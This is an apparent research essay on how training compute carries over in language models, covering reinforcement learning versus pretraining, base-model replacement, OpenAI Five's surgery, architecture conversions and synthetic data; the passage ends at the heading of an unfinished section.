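When reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a developer can reuse a smaller share of the total. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, the base model accounts for 99% of the total. If they use equal amounts, the base model accounts for half, and if reinforcement learning uses ten times as much, it accounts for 9%.

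An incumbent's lead from already having a pretrained base model shrinks as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute. For R1, a newcomer without a base would have needed about 19 times as much chip time as DeepSeek used after pretraining. With budgets growing fourfold a year, that puts the newcomer a little over two years behind. When reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the newcomer needs twice as much as the incumbent and is six months behind. If 15% of Composer 2.5's compute was Moonshot's pretraining, a newcomer needs only 1.2 times as much as Cursor and is about six weeks behind.

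If reinforcement learning from random weights is infeasible, the base model is still a prerequisite, whether it makes up 99% of the compute or 9%. But as its share shrinks, a forecaster who forgets to count it makes a smaller mistake. Most of her uncertainty is then about reinforcement learning, and Ord and Epoch AI disagree about the slope she needs.

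## Whether reinforcement learning works without a pretrained base

If reinforcement learning (RL) cannot start without a pretrained base model, a newcomer needs one, even if it accounts for only a small share of the total training compute. Whether RL can start without one depends on S, the compute it would need from random weights. Nobody seems to have measured S for a language model, because developers start RL from a pretrained network. For open-ended text, a short calculation gives an S far beyond any compute budget. Experiments on small models suggest that a modest amount of pretraining is enough for RL to start working on easy problems, and that further pretraining makes each later unit of RL compute more effective.

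### Why an untrained network earns no reward

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the right answer to a question is one particular sequence of five. A network with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so it writes that sequence about 3 times in 10²⁴ attempts. With no rewarded attempts to reinforce, training stagnates, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes.

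A model with a billion weights uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to write five tokens, so it would need some 3 × 10³³ FLOP on average to earn its first reward, for one correct answer to one question. That is three million times the largest run in Ruth and Owen's example, and training compute growing fourfold a year would take almost 11 years to increase that much.

Solutions to real tasks often run to thousands of tokens, which makes them harder to find by chance. But the checker usually looks only at the final answer, which is easier to reach because many different texts lead to it. If the answer is a single token, a random network finds it once in 50,000 tries on average, which takes little compute. However, rewarding a lucky guess does little to help the network answer the next question.

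The number of options at each step matters as much as the number of steps. In the chess-playing language models described earlier, the vocabulary has 81 tokens and a move takes four, so a random network would produce a particular move about once in 43 million tries and a particular two-move solution about once in 2 × 10¹⁵. Board-game programs such as AlphaZero, which learned from self-play alone, choose only among the legal moves, usually a few dozen.

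Pretraining changes these odds enormously. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of its competition problems before R1-Zero's training began.

### Pretraining as the missing prior

The AI researcher Shunyu Yao argues in *The Second Half* (2025) that pretraining supplied what RL had lacked for decades. He divides RL into the learning algorithm, the environment in which the model acts, and the prior, or what the model knows before RL begins. Researchers worked mostly on the algorithm and began nearly every experiment from scratch. OpenAI focused on environments, with projects meant to turn the internet and the computer into a game. Its agents learned to play Dota 2 and control a robotic hand, but they never came close to browsing the web, and skill in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao says it became clear only with GPT-2 and GPT-3 that the missing part was a network that had already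 learned language and common sense from text.

A pretrained base was not enough in Yao's own early work. In 2019 he fine-tuned GPT-2 and applied RL to text-based games, but the agent needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not help with new ones. Yao thinks this happened because games differ so much from ordinary internet text, and that the gap closed only when models could think in words before acting.

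Letting a model write any thought it likes ought to make exploration harder, because it adds endless options that earn no reward themselves. If one of two boxes holds $1 million, a random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but if somebody adds endless empty boxes, it is worth nothing. Yao argues that a pretrained model has seen similar options before and so has some idea which are worth trying.

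This argument relies on the historical record, which can't isolate the effect of the pretrained prior because the agents that later succeeded also had far more compute and better algorithms. Isolating that effect requires an experiment that varies the pretraining and holds everything else fixed.

### Varying pretraining and RL together

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues trained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, to predict the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess. They then instruction-tuned the models on puzzles, using reasoning traces assembled from lines of play that a pretrained model had proposed. Finally, they ran RL with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. Their main analysis compares 36 combinations of pretraining and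 RL.

Over the range they tested, the share of puzzles solved followed a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute C:

R = a + s · log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here C₀ is a fixed reference amount of compute, a is the score at that amount, and s is the gain from each tenfold increase. Both a and s depended on the base. Bases with lower pretraining loss (the average next-token penalty on games held out of training) had higher a. The rank correlation between low loss and high a was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 is a perfect match in order. Pretraining loss predicted the score after heavy RL better than the score before any RL.

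The slope s rose with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and slightly with model size. The fit uses the logarithm of the token count, so each doubling of the pretraining text adds a fixed amount to the slope, although the paper's abstract describes the rise as linear in tokens.

As an invented example, suppose one base gives a = 0.30 and s = 0.05, and a developer wants a score of 0.40. She needs 100 times C₀ of RL. With a better base that gives a = 0.35 and s = 0.06, she needs only about 7 times C₀. These modest improvements in the base cut M by a factor of almost 15.

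Shen and colleagues describe the law as local. On easy puzzles, the stronger models already scored close to the maximum, and their slopes shrank. They never ran RL from random weights, which they describe as not yet practical for language models. They did find that RL produced little improvement when it started from weakly pretrained checkpoints (saved copies of a network partway through training).

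The chess test was repeated on text with a model of a billion weights. The model trained on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and 14 versions were saved between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Each version then had the same instruction tuning and RL on 24,900 maths problems. Again, versions with lower pretraining loss performed better after RL, and the slope rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens. This is weaker evidence than the chess result because loss falls as tokens accumulate in a single training run, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

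### How little exposure is enough

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) asked what a base must contain before RL can build on it. They generated arithmetic word problems by computer, so they knew exactly what was in the network's training data. Each problem was a chain of operations presented as a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained a network with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens.

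In the key experiment, the pretraining text contained problems of 2 to 20 operations in one kind of story, but only 2-operation problems in a second kind. RL then used 200,000 problems of all lengths, split evenly between the two kinds of story. When the second kind made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining text, RL failed to carry problem-solving skill over to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

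This is one of the few published measurements that bear on how much compute RL needs to replace pretraining. By the paper's own conversion, which assumes six attempts per problem at 2,048 tokens each, the RL on the second kind of story took about as much compute as 2 billion tokens of ordinary training. Raising that kind of story from 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining text adds about 90 million tokens. So RL did not make up for the missing text even with more than 20 times the compute. With that much RL, the network still needed more pretraining on the second kind of story itself. The other 99% of the text had nothing to do with that kind of story, although it did teach the network to handle long chains.

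The same researchers tested mid-training, which is next-token training on text close to the RL tasks. Cursor calls this continued pretraining. They started from a base model trained on problems of up to 10 operations and divided a fixed budget between mid-training and RL, both of which used problems of 11 to 14 operations.

On new problems of that length, mid-training alone or with a little RL did better than training mostly with RL. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, a modest amount of mid-training followed by heavy RL did best. Mid-training plus RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these problems. Since the total compute was the same, each unit moved to mid-training must have saved more than one unit of RL, which means a carry-over ratio above 1. However, the mid-training text consisted of correct worked solutions, which developers often lack for problems beyond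 a model's current ability.

### Starting RL early in pretraining

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, by Rachit Bansal, Clara Mohri and colleagues at Harvard, comes closest to removing the pretrained base. They pretrained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints and applying RL directly to each one.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. RL raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, applying RL directly to the checkpoint matched instruction tuning followed by RL, even though the RL-only model saw no worked solutions in post-training.

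The early result was inconsistent across runs. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a great deal, while others that differed only in the random numbers they used did not improve at all. Bansal and colleagues ran each setup four times and reported the best run. In one comparison at 4 billion tokens, a good run and a bad one had almost the same reward curve during training and differed only in how well they did on new problems, so a developer watching the reward would not have noticed the failure.

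Mathematics also made up 20% of the text, an unusually large share. That is a lot of exposure by the standard of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, and a base trained on ordinary web text might need many more tokens to reach the same point.

On MATH, a set of competition-level problems, RL from the checkpoints gained 5% to 10% but never caught up with instruction tuning. Pretraining a network four times as large on the same text raised scores before and after RL but not the gain between them. After the team instead added 10 billion tokens heavy in maths and reasoning, RL matched instruction tuning. The extra text raised pretraining compute by only 20%, compared with 300% for the larger network.

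Making more attempts per problem did little to overcome rare rewards. Training with 64 attempts ended at about the same level as training with 5, and 5 used compute more efficiently at first, particularly on hard problems. The base model's own score when it had several attempts at each problem did predict success.

### Putting reward into pretraining itself

Some researchers want to bring RL into pretraining instead of moving it earlier. Bansal and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the model writes some reasoning before it predicts the next token. In the other, it reasons about the next sentence, and the training software scores the result against the real text. Both use ordinary text for the right answers, so developers aren't limited to problems that a program can check. But these methods often start from a conventionally pretrained model, so they don't show that RL can work without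 pretraining.

Bansal and colleagues also combined RL with instruction tuning by averaging an update from each at every step. Among the recipes with one worked solution per problem, this one solved the most problems given 32 attempts at every checkpoint they tried, but it did worse on the first attempt.

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), a position paper, proposes RL from scratch as an alternative to next-token pretraining. In its experiments with obscure programming languages, language models reasoned well only on material close to their training data. According to the paper, this is because pretraining ties reasoning to knowledge. It suggests teaching reasoning first, through a curriculum of synthetic tasks.

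A curriculum is a sensible response to the exploration problem, because a random network can sometimes succeed at a task with a very short answer and then move on to longer ones. If this worked for language, S would fall by many orders of magnitude, but so far it is a proposal.

### Whether RL only sharpens what the base can do

Even with a pretrained base, researchers disagree about whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after RL it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

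Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that across mathematics, code and visual reasoning, RL-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. To check that the base model was not just guessing, they read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They conclude that RL stays within the limits of the base model, while distillation from a stronger model can extend them.

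If Yue and colleagues are right, the base sets a limit that no amount of M will raise. But what a base "can already do" depends on how many attempts it gets. They acknowledge that if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, even random tokens would include every solution. Their claim is still meaningful because their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

Later work has reproduced the loss. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL on Qwen3-14B, an open model, raised pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 (the share solved at least once in 64 attempts) from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where RL commits the model to a wrong approach.

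Three of the studies above found that RL did more than sharpen the model's existing preferences. Shen and colleagues tested this directly. If RL only sharpened, each move's new probability would be its old one raised to a fixed power and rescaled. With a power of 2, for example, a 60:40 preference would become 69:31. This rule fit only moderately well, and the power varied from position to position. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it lifted some correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

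That finding is closer to the opposing view than it sounds. A base model that picks the right move 1% of the time has a 72% chance of finding it at least once in 128 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count the puzzle as one the base model can already solve.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue think the two camps tested problems of different difficulty. In their experiments, RL never improved pass@128 on problems as short as those in pretraining, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. RL did improve pass@128 on longer problems, provided the problems used for RL were slightly too hard for the base model.

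Bansal and colleagues blame instruction tuning. In their runs, RL after instruction tuning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the checkpoint raised both. Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their maths experiments, and the base models still overtook the RL-trained ones when given enough attempts. Bansal and colleagues may have got a different result because their checkpoints were weaker and had more room to improve, or because they stopped at 32 attempts.

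In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much RL changes a pretrained model. RL had raised the pass@1 of a Qwen3 base with 4 billion weights from 10% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers let the base write the solutions, but inserted the RL model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base's. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Merely forcing the base to begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35%.

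Sharpening the base's probabilities did not improve results on these problems. With 256 attempts, the base and RL model combined solved 67.5% of them, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone. So the base supplies nearly all the text and much of the variety, but making it more confident does not reproduce the few decisions that RL contributes.

Carry-over depends mainly on whether RL can keep improving a model over repeated rounds. If RL can turn a solution the model finds once in a thousand attempts into one it finds reliably, and the model can then occasionally solve harder problems, the base determines only the starting point. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend this approach, with developers choosing new problems as the model improves. If the variety of solutions shrinks with each round, as in Yue and colleagues' results, improvement stops and the developer needs a better base. Cursor's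 report that Composer 2 improved on both measures favours the first possibility, but it covers one model and one company's tasks.

### Prerequisite, head start or multiplier

The first test of whether compute carries over is to remove the pretrained base, and this has so far been done only by calculation. The calculation implies that RL on free text needs pretraining when the reward comes only at the end, but it does not cover RL with a curriculum or a smaller set of options.

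The amount of pretraining RL needs may also be small. Pretraining a billion weights on 4 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a day's work for a single H100 at 30% of its peak. That was enough, in a lucky run, for RL to reach 18% on grade-school maths. A frontier base uses millions of times more compute, but nearly all of it is at most a head start for RL on grade-school maths, not a requirement. Nobody has published how much pretraining RL needs before it starts to work on olympiad problems or programming. It probably needs much more, especially in subjects that make up a tiny fraction of the available text.

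Beyond the threshold, more pretraining raises both the score and the return on further RL. But researchers have varied the amount of pretraining from the start only in small models.

| Experiment | Weights | Largest pretraining run (FLOP) | Role of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue, arithmetic stories | 100 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | Prerequisite for an unfamiliar kind of problem |
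| Shen and colleagues, chess | 5 million to 1 billion | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ | Multiplier |
| Shen and colleagues, maths text | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | Multiplier |
| Bansal and colleagues, maths text | 1 billion and 4 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | Small threshold, then a head start |

DeepSeek used about 2,500 times as much compute as the largest of these to pretrain the base of R1, and a frontier run in 2025 used about 80,000 times as much. Cursor's test on a 30-billion-weight model is nearer to commercial scale, but it varied only the continued pretraining of a finished base. Applying the chess law to a frontier model means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, and the trend already departs from a straight line on easy puzzles.

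## What survives when the base model itself is replaced

Better pretraining makes later reinforcement learning (RL) more effective, so developers have good reason to replace their base model from time to time. But RL changes the weights of one particular base, and a newly pretrained base doesn't have those changes. A developer can't simply copy them over, because training from different random values gives each weight a different role. A change that helped at one position in the old network would be noise at the same position in the new one, even if both have the same shape.

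A developer who replaces the base model keeps everything that isn't stored in the weights, such as the practice problems, the programs that check answers and the settings that worked. The developer can also have the old model write training examples for the new one, as DeepSeek did when it returned to V3-Base partway through making R1. The RL training may have to be repeated, though. When RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, repeating it added little. If RL uses as much compute as pretraining and all of it has to be repeated, a new base takes twice as much compute as its pretraining alone.

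Companies rarely train the same system twice, so it is hard to find out how much a developer has to repeat. OpenAI retrained its video-game system, OpenAI Five, in 2019.

### Surgery on OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five was a network of about 159 million weights, and five copies of it played as a team. It started from random weights and learned by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, two games to none, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. It played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 characters.

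Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why they kept changing their system's design during ten months of training. They added inputs and actions, tried new network designs, and had to follow the publisher's updates to the game, one of which reached the system eight days before the match against OG. A technique they called surgery let them keep the trained network through each change.

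The developers' rule for surgery was that the altered network should choose every action with the same probability as the old one in every situation. Suppose a layer has two units with outputs of 3 and 5, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 1 and adds the results to get 11. The developers add a third unit with random incoming weights, and its output is 7. If they set its outgoing weight to 0, the total is still 11 and the network plays exactly as before. Further training then changes that weight if the new unit is useful. The incoming weights have to be random because new units that started out identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. New inputs are also added with weights that start at 0.

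Some changes broke the rule. When OpenAI doubled the network's memory, the new units fed back into themselves, so starting them at zero would have left them identical to one another forever. The team instead used random starting values, as large as possible without noticeably lowering the system's skill. It introduced new actions gradually, in a growing share of the training games. One such action was buying a dead character back into the game, which a hand-written script had controlled until then. The network was worse at this than the script, and without the gradual introduction, the rest of its strategy adapted to games full of bad buybacks.

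Surgery could rarely remove anything, so the network kept receiving obsolete inputs, which the team set to constants. One leftover was a set of 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment. A team member accidentally found that replacing them with zeros made the system win about 55% of games against the unaltered version.

### What the restart showed

OpenAI performed over twenty surgeries on OpenAI Five, which had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, by its match against OG. OpenAI then trained a second network, Rerun, from random weights, using the final design throughout. After two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

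Continuing with the old weights still made sense during the project. Twenty restarts at two months each would have taken 40 months. If each had used as much compute as Rerun, together they would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly four times what OpenAI Five did. Berner and colleagues call the 40-month estimate naive, since they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart.

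Reusing the old weights, though, could save much less compute than had gone into training them. Rerun passed their level of skill using 150, so S, the compute needed from scratch, was at most 150, and inheriting the weights could not have saved more than that. The carry-over ratio was therefore at most 150/770, or about 0.2. The long run also levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. Surgery may have caused this, but OpenAI Five had also gone through months of trial and error with its training settings, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

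The team could not have done Rerun in 2018, because they learned how to do it from the long run. By the time they started Rerun, they had the final inputs and rewards, and they needed to change only four training settings during the run. They still had a problem with one item in the game, the Divine Rapier, which drops when its owner dies and can pass to the enemy. OpenAI Five had encountered it late in training without trouble, but the Rerun network, which had the item available from the start, got worse as it began to use it. After the team banned the item, the network continued to improve.

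The compute figures cover only the chips that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of spending on the run. Most of the rest went to playing the training games. OpenAI Five's total also leaves out any compute the team used before its last restart, but Rerun's total has no such omission.

A language-model developer who replaces her base model is in a similar position to the team that started Rerun. If her earlier RL compute went largely into finding a recipe, she may need to repeat only a fraction of it. The one-fifth figure is specific to Dota 2, where RL could start from random weights. Her new base is better than the old one, which should help, but her earlier RL may have included much less trial and error than the ten-month Dota 2 project, whose team was still inventing the task. In that case, she would need to repeat a larger share.

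### Teaching a new network from an old one

Surgery requires the new network to resemble the old one. Agarwal and colleagues wanted a method that works between any two designs, and they called the general practice of reusing earlier training "reincarnating" RL. QDagger, which they used to transfer a trained Atari network's skill to a deeper one, addresses a case they considered hard.

The old system (the teacher) is available only as a policy, which gives the probability of each action in a given situation. The new system (the student) estimates the total future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A student that only copies the teacher's choices doesn't learn these estimates. The researchers also required that the student could have any architecture, that it should stop depending on the teacher, and that the procedure should use fewer resources than starting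 over.

QDagger trains the student on the penalty

L = L_TD − λ Σₐ π_T(a|s) log π(a|s)

averaged over situations s. The first term is the ordinary RL penalty. It measures how far the student's estimate for an action is from the reward that followed plus its own estimate for the next situation. In the second term, π_T(a|s) is the teacher's probability of action a, and π(a|s) is the student's, computed from its estimates. If the teacher goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, a student that is undecided between them has a second term of 0.69λ, and one that matches the teacher has 0.33λ. The student first trains on recordings of the teacher's games and then on its own. Meanwhile λ falls to zero, so that the student follows the teacher at first and the game's rewards in the end.

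In the main test in *Beyond Tabula Rasa* (Agarwal and Schwarzer, 2022), the teacher had trained for 400 million frames on each of ten Atari games, which takes a week on one chip. The student trained for 10 million frames, which takes a few hours. A student without a teacher reached about 0.4 of the teacher's score. With QDagger, the student had overtaken the teacher by the end and outscored it in 75% of runs. None of the five existing methods tested matched the teacher. Learning from the recordings alone recovered about half of the teacher's performance.

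The student here had the same design as the teacher, so S is the teacher's 400 million frames. The ratio is just under 1, excluding the time spent on the recordings. In the earlier example, the transfer to a deeper network with a different algorithm was worth only about a quarter as much.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the effect of fading out imitation during training. A student that only imitated its teacher ended up about as good as the teacher. A student that combined RL with a constant amount of imitation surpassed the teacher and then stalled, while the QDagger student, whose imitation faded out, kept improving. Two teachers with nearly equal scores produced students of different quality, so the teacher's score alone does not determine how much a new system gets from it. If language models behave similarly, a new base model that trains on an old model's answers will catch up with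 that model with little compute, but will need new RL to surpass it.

### Growing a network

Sometimes a developer wants to change the architecture but keep the weights. The simplest such change is to make the network bigger. A method called Net2Net splits existing units into copies and scales down their outgoing weights, so the larger network computes the same function, as in OpenAI's surgery. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) points out that in transformers, the standard architecture for language models, such methods usually preserve the function only approximately. It proposes a version that preserves the function exactly.

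*LEMON* (2023) measured the compute saved by expanding a smaller network to train BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. A network expanded from six layers of width 384 to twelve layers of width 768 reached a set level of accuracy with 25.5% less compute than one trained at full size from the start. Starting from width 512 saved 33.2%.

Whether that made the small network worth training depends on how much compute its own training took. With half the layers and half the width, it has about an eighth of the weights. If it trained for as many steps as the large one normally would, and the reported saving doesn't count that training, each unit of compute spent on it saved about two units later. It would then be worth planning from the start to grow a small model into a larger one. However, *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports that a small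 model trained on far more text than usual for its size makes a poor starting point for a larger one.

### From a dense model to a mixture of experts

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture of experts, such as DeepSeek-V3-Base, has a small router that picks which blocks, or experts, process each token. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp et al., 2022) converted dense models into mixtures of experts by copying one block into several identical experts, adding a new router and continuing the training. With about half of the original pretraining compute added, the converted models clearly beat the dense ones. They also beat mixtures trained from scratch with as much compute as the dense model had used.

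That advantage ended sooner in a later test. *OLMoE* (2024) describes converting a dense model with about a billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture of eight experts with two active at a time. The converted model led at first, but a mixture trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the dense model's total, and then moved ahead. In the earlier work, the advantage lasted until the new model had used 120% of the dense model's compute.

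At the crossover, S and M were equal and the carry-over ratio was zero, even though one of the models had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. The developers suspect that the dense model's weights were too settled for further training to change them much. Converting the dense model also meant keeping its older design choices, including how its weights were initialized. The developers planned to train for 5 trillion tokens, well past the crossover, so they started from scratch.

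*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also concludes that a dense checkpoint was "not a compelling prerequisite". It explains that copied experts all begin as the same function and must first diverge, whereas independent ones can specialise from the start. If dense pretraining and later sparse training share one budget, training the dense model also leaves fewer tokens for the final model. Conversion is still the better choice for a developer who already has the dense model and can do only a little more training.

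### From next-token prediction to diffusion

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order rather than from left to right. In training, the software hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and penalises the model for its errors on the hidden ones. It divides the penalty by the share hidden, so that passages with few gaps count as much as passages with many.

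In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model trained on 18 trillion tokens, and continued with 580 billion tokens of diffusion training. Qwen2.5-7B predicts each token from its internal state at the previous position, and they kept this arrangement when training Dream to fill in blanks. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, had to be high enough for the model to learn diffusion but low enough to preserve the language ability it already had.

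LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size, trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and did worse than Dream on every test they report.

| Test | LLaDA 8B, base | Dream 7B, base | Qwen2.5 7B, base | Dream 7B, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70.9 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 30.7 | 39.6 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 75.5 |
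| HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 55.5 | 84.8 |

Compared with LLaDA, the conversion saved at least 1.7 trillion tokens of diffusion training, for a ratio of at least 0.1. That saving alone would not justify pretraining Qwen, but Qwen already existed. Dream also solved 81% of small Sudoku puzzles, compared with 21% for Qwen.

The last two columns show how far Dream falls behind Qwen after post-training. Dream's base model almost matches Qwen's, but Qwen's post-training, which included RL, nearly doubled its MATH score, while Dream's light instruction tuning did not improve its own. Dream started from Qwen's base weights, so it did not include Qwen's post-training.

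Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, found that a developer can add it afterwards. They subtract the weights of the ordinary base model from those of its post-trained version, which leaves only the changes made by post-training. They then scale these changes by a factor α and add them to the diffusion base:

new weights = D + α (A_post − A_base)

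Transferring the changes takes no further training. Applying the changes from Qwen's post-training to Dream raised its score on a 500-problem version of MATH by 19.4 points. In a controlled test, the researchers trained the ordinary model and the diffusion model on the same 100,000 maths examples. Transferring the ordinary model's changes to the diffusion model recovered much of the gain from training the diffusion model directly, and sometimes exceeded it. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction. Averaging them gave better results than using either alone. The researchers report that updates from RL also transfer.

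This is the clearest published case of RL compute carrying over, as weights, to a model that generates text in a different way. The transfer works because the diffusion model descends from the same base model, so the weights still roughly correspond. The weights of a base model pretrained from scratch don't correspond in this way.

### From standard to linear attention

In a standard transformer, the attention mechanism compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Linear attention replaces the comparison with a summary of fixed size. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Qwen models to RWKV, an architecture of this kind, in three steps:

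1. They copy the old weights, put new attention blocks beside the old ones, and train the new blocks to produce the same outputs, on 100 million tokens.
2. They remove the old blocks and train the whole network to match the original model's next-token probabilities, on 250 to 700 million tokens.
3. They train briefly on longer texts, on another 100 million tokens.

The team estimates that conversion usually takes a total of 350 to 700 million training tokens, less than 0.005% of what the original models trained on. Converting the 72-billion-weight version costs less than $2,000 and, by the team's timings, takes under three days on eight chips. A converted 7-billion-weight version scored 68.2 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 71.7 for its original.

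Reasoning suffered much more. When the team converted a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, the converted model solved 27.6% of a set of maths problems with answers of up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 59.9% for the original. Halving the token limit lowered the original's score by 18.5 points and the converted model's by only 1.7, so the converted model gained almost nothing from thinking for longer. Goldstein and colleagues think that factual knowledge sits mostly in the parts of the network they left in place, and that the converted model makes poor use of its own earlier text. They suggest that conversion might need training text closer to the original model's own reasoning. The conversion thus kept the knowledge from pretraining with very little extra compute, but largely lost the ability that depends on long answers.

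### How long developers keep one base

The largest developers seldom say which base a product uses, so most of the evidence comes from outside analysts.

| Base | Models built on it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1, o3, the GPT-5 series | SemiAnalysis (Epoch AI thinks o3 may have used GPT-4.1) |
| Not named | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | ChinaTalk |
| Not named | Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | ChinaTalk |
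| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero, R1 | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2, Composer 2.5 | Cursor |

If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI kept one base model for about 18 months, but it continued pretraining during that time. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, estimates from prices and speeds that GPT-4o and other models of mid-2024 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, so GPT-4o must have had a new base. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. It performed about as well as, or better than, tmychow predicted from its pretraining compute using a trend fitted to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models. Yet it did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model 50 times cheaper to use, and six weeks after GPT-4.5's release OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

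GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so the comparison shows how much a larger base can lack if its developer hasn't repeated the RL. In tmychow's view, developers would return to larger bases anyway, because RL has to cover many subjects one by one and long answers are expensive to serve. OpenAI's perplexity figures fit this view, because they began improving again with GPT-5.3, which suggests a new base at about that point. None of these sources reports how much RL a new base needed compared with the old one.

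As compute budgets grow, repeating earlier training takes up a smaller share of them. If compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run of 18 months ago used an eighth of the compute of today's largest, so repeating all of it would add about a month to a forecast. Cursor's next model will have a new base with none of the weight changes that took 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. But it will use ten times the total compute, so repeating all of that work would take only 8.5% of its budget.

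## Synthetic data: how earlier models' compute reaches later ones

A developer who replaces her base model can have the old one write training text, called synthetic data, for the new one. In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the output of another (the teacher). Teacher and student can have different owners, so a developer can also benefit from compute that a rival paid for.

How much of the teacher's compute reaches the student depends on how the synthetic text is used. In post-training, stronger teachers have produced stronger students, and a student with a good teacher needs far less reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, developers mostly use models to rewrite web pages, and models with one to eight billion weights do this about as well as much larger ones.

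### Four routes

Model output reaches later models in four main ways:

1. A developer collects questions and a teacher answers them. The student then trains on the answers with the next-token penalty, as in instruction tuning.
2. A model answers each question many times, and a program or another model checks the answers. The developer keeps only the correct ones as training examples. The teacher here can be an earlier version of the student.
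3. A model rewrites existing web pages, for example as clear articles or as questions with answers, and the developer adds the results to the pretraining text.
4. People post model output on the web, and developers collect those pages with everything else for the next pretraining run.

Checking the answers can make the training set better than the model that wrote it, but the model may need many attempts to produce a correct solution. It needs five on average if it solves the problem 20% of the time, and 100 if it solves it 1% of the time. If it never solves the problem, more attempts don't help.

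### How DeepSeek used its own models

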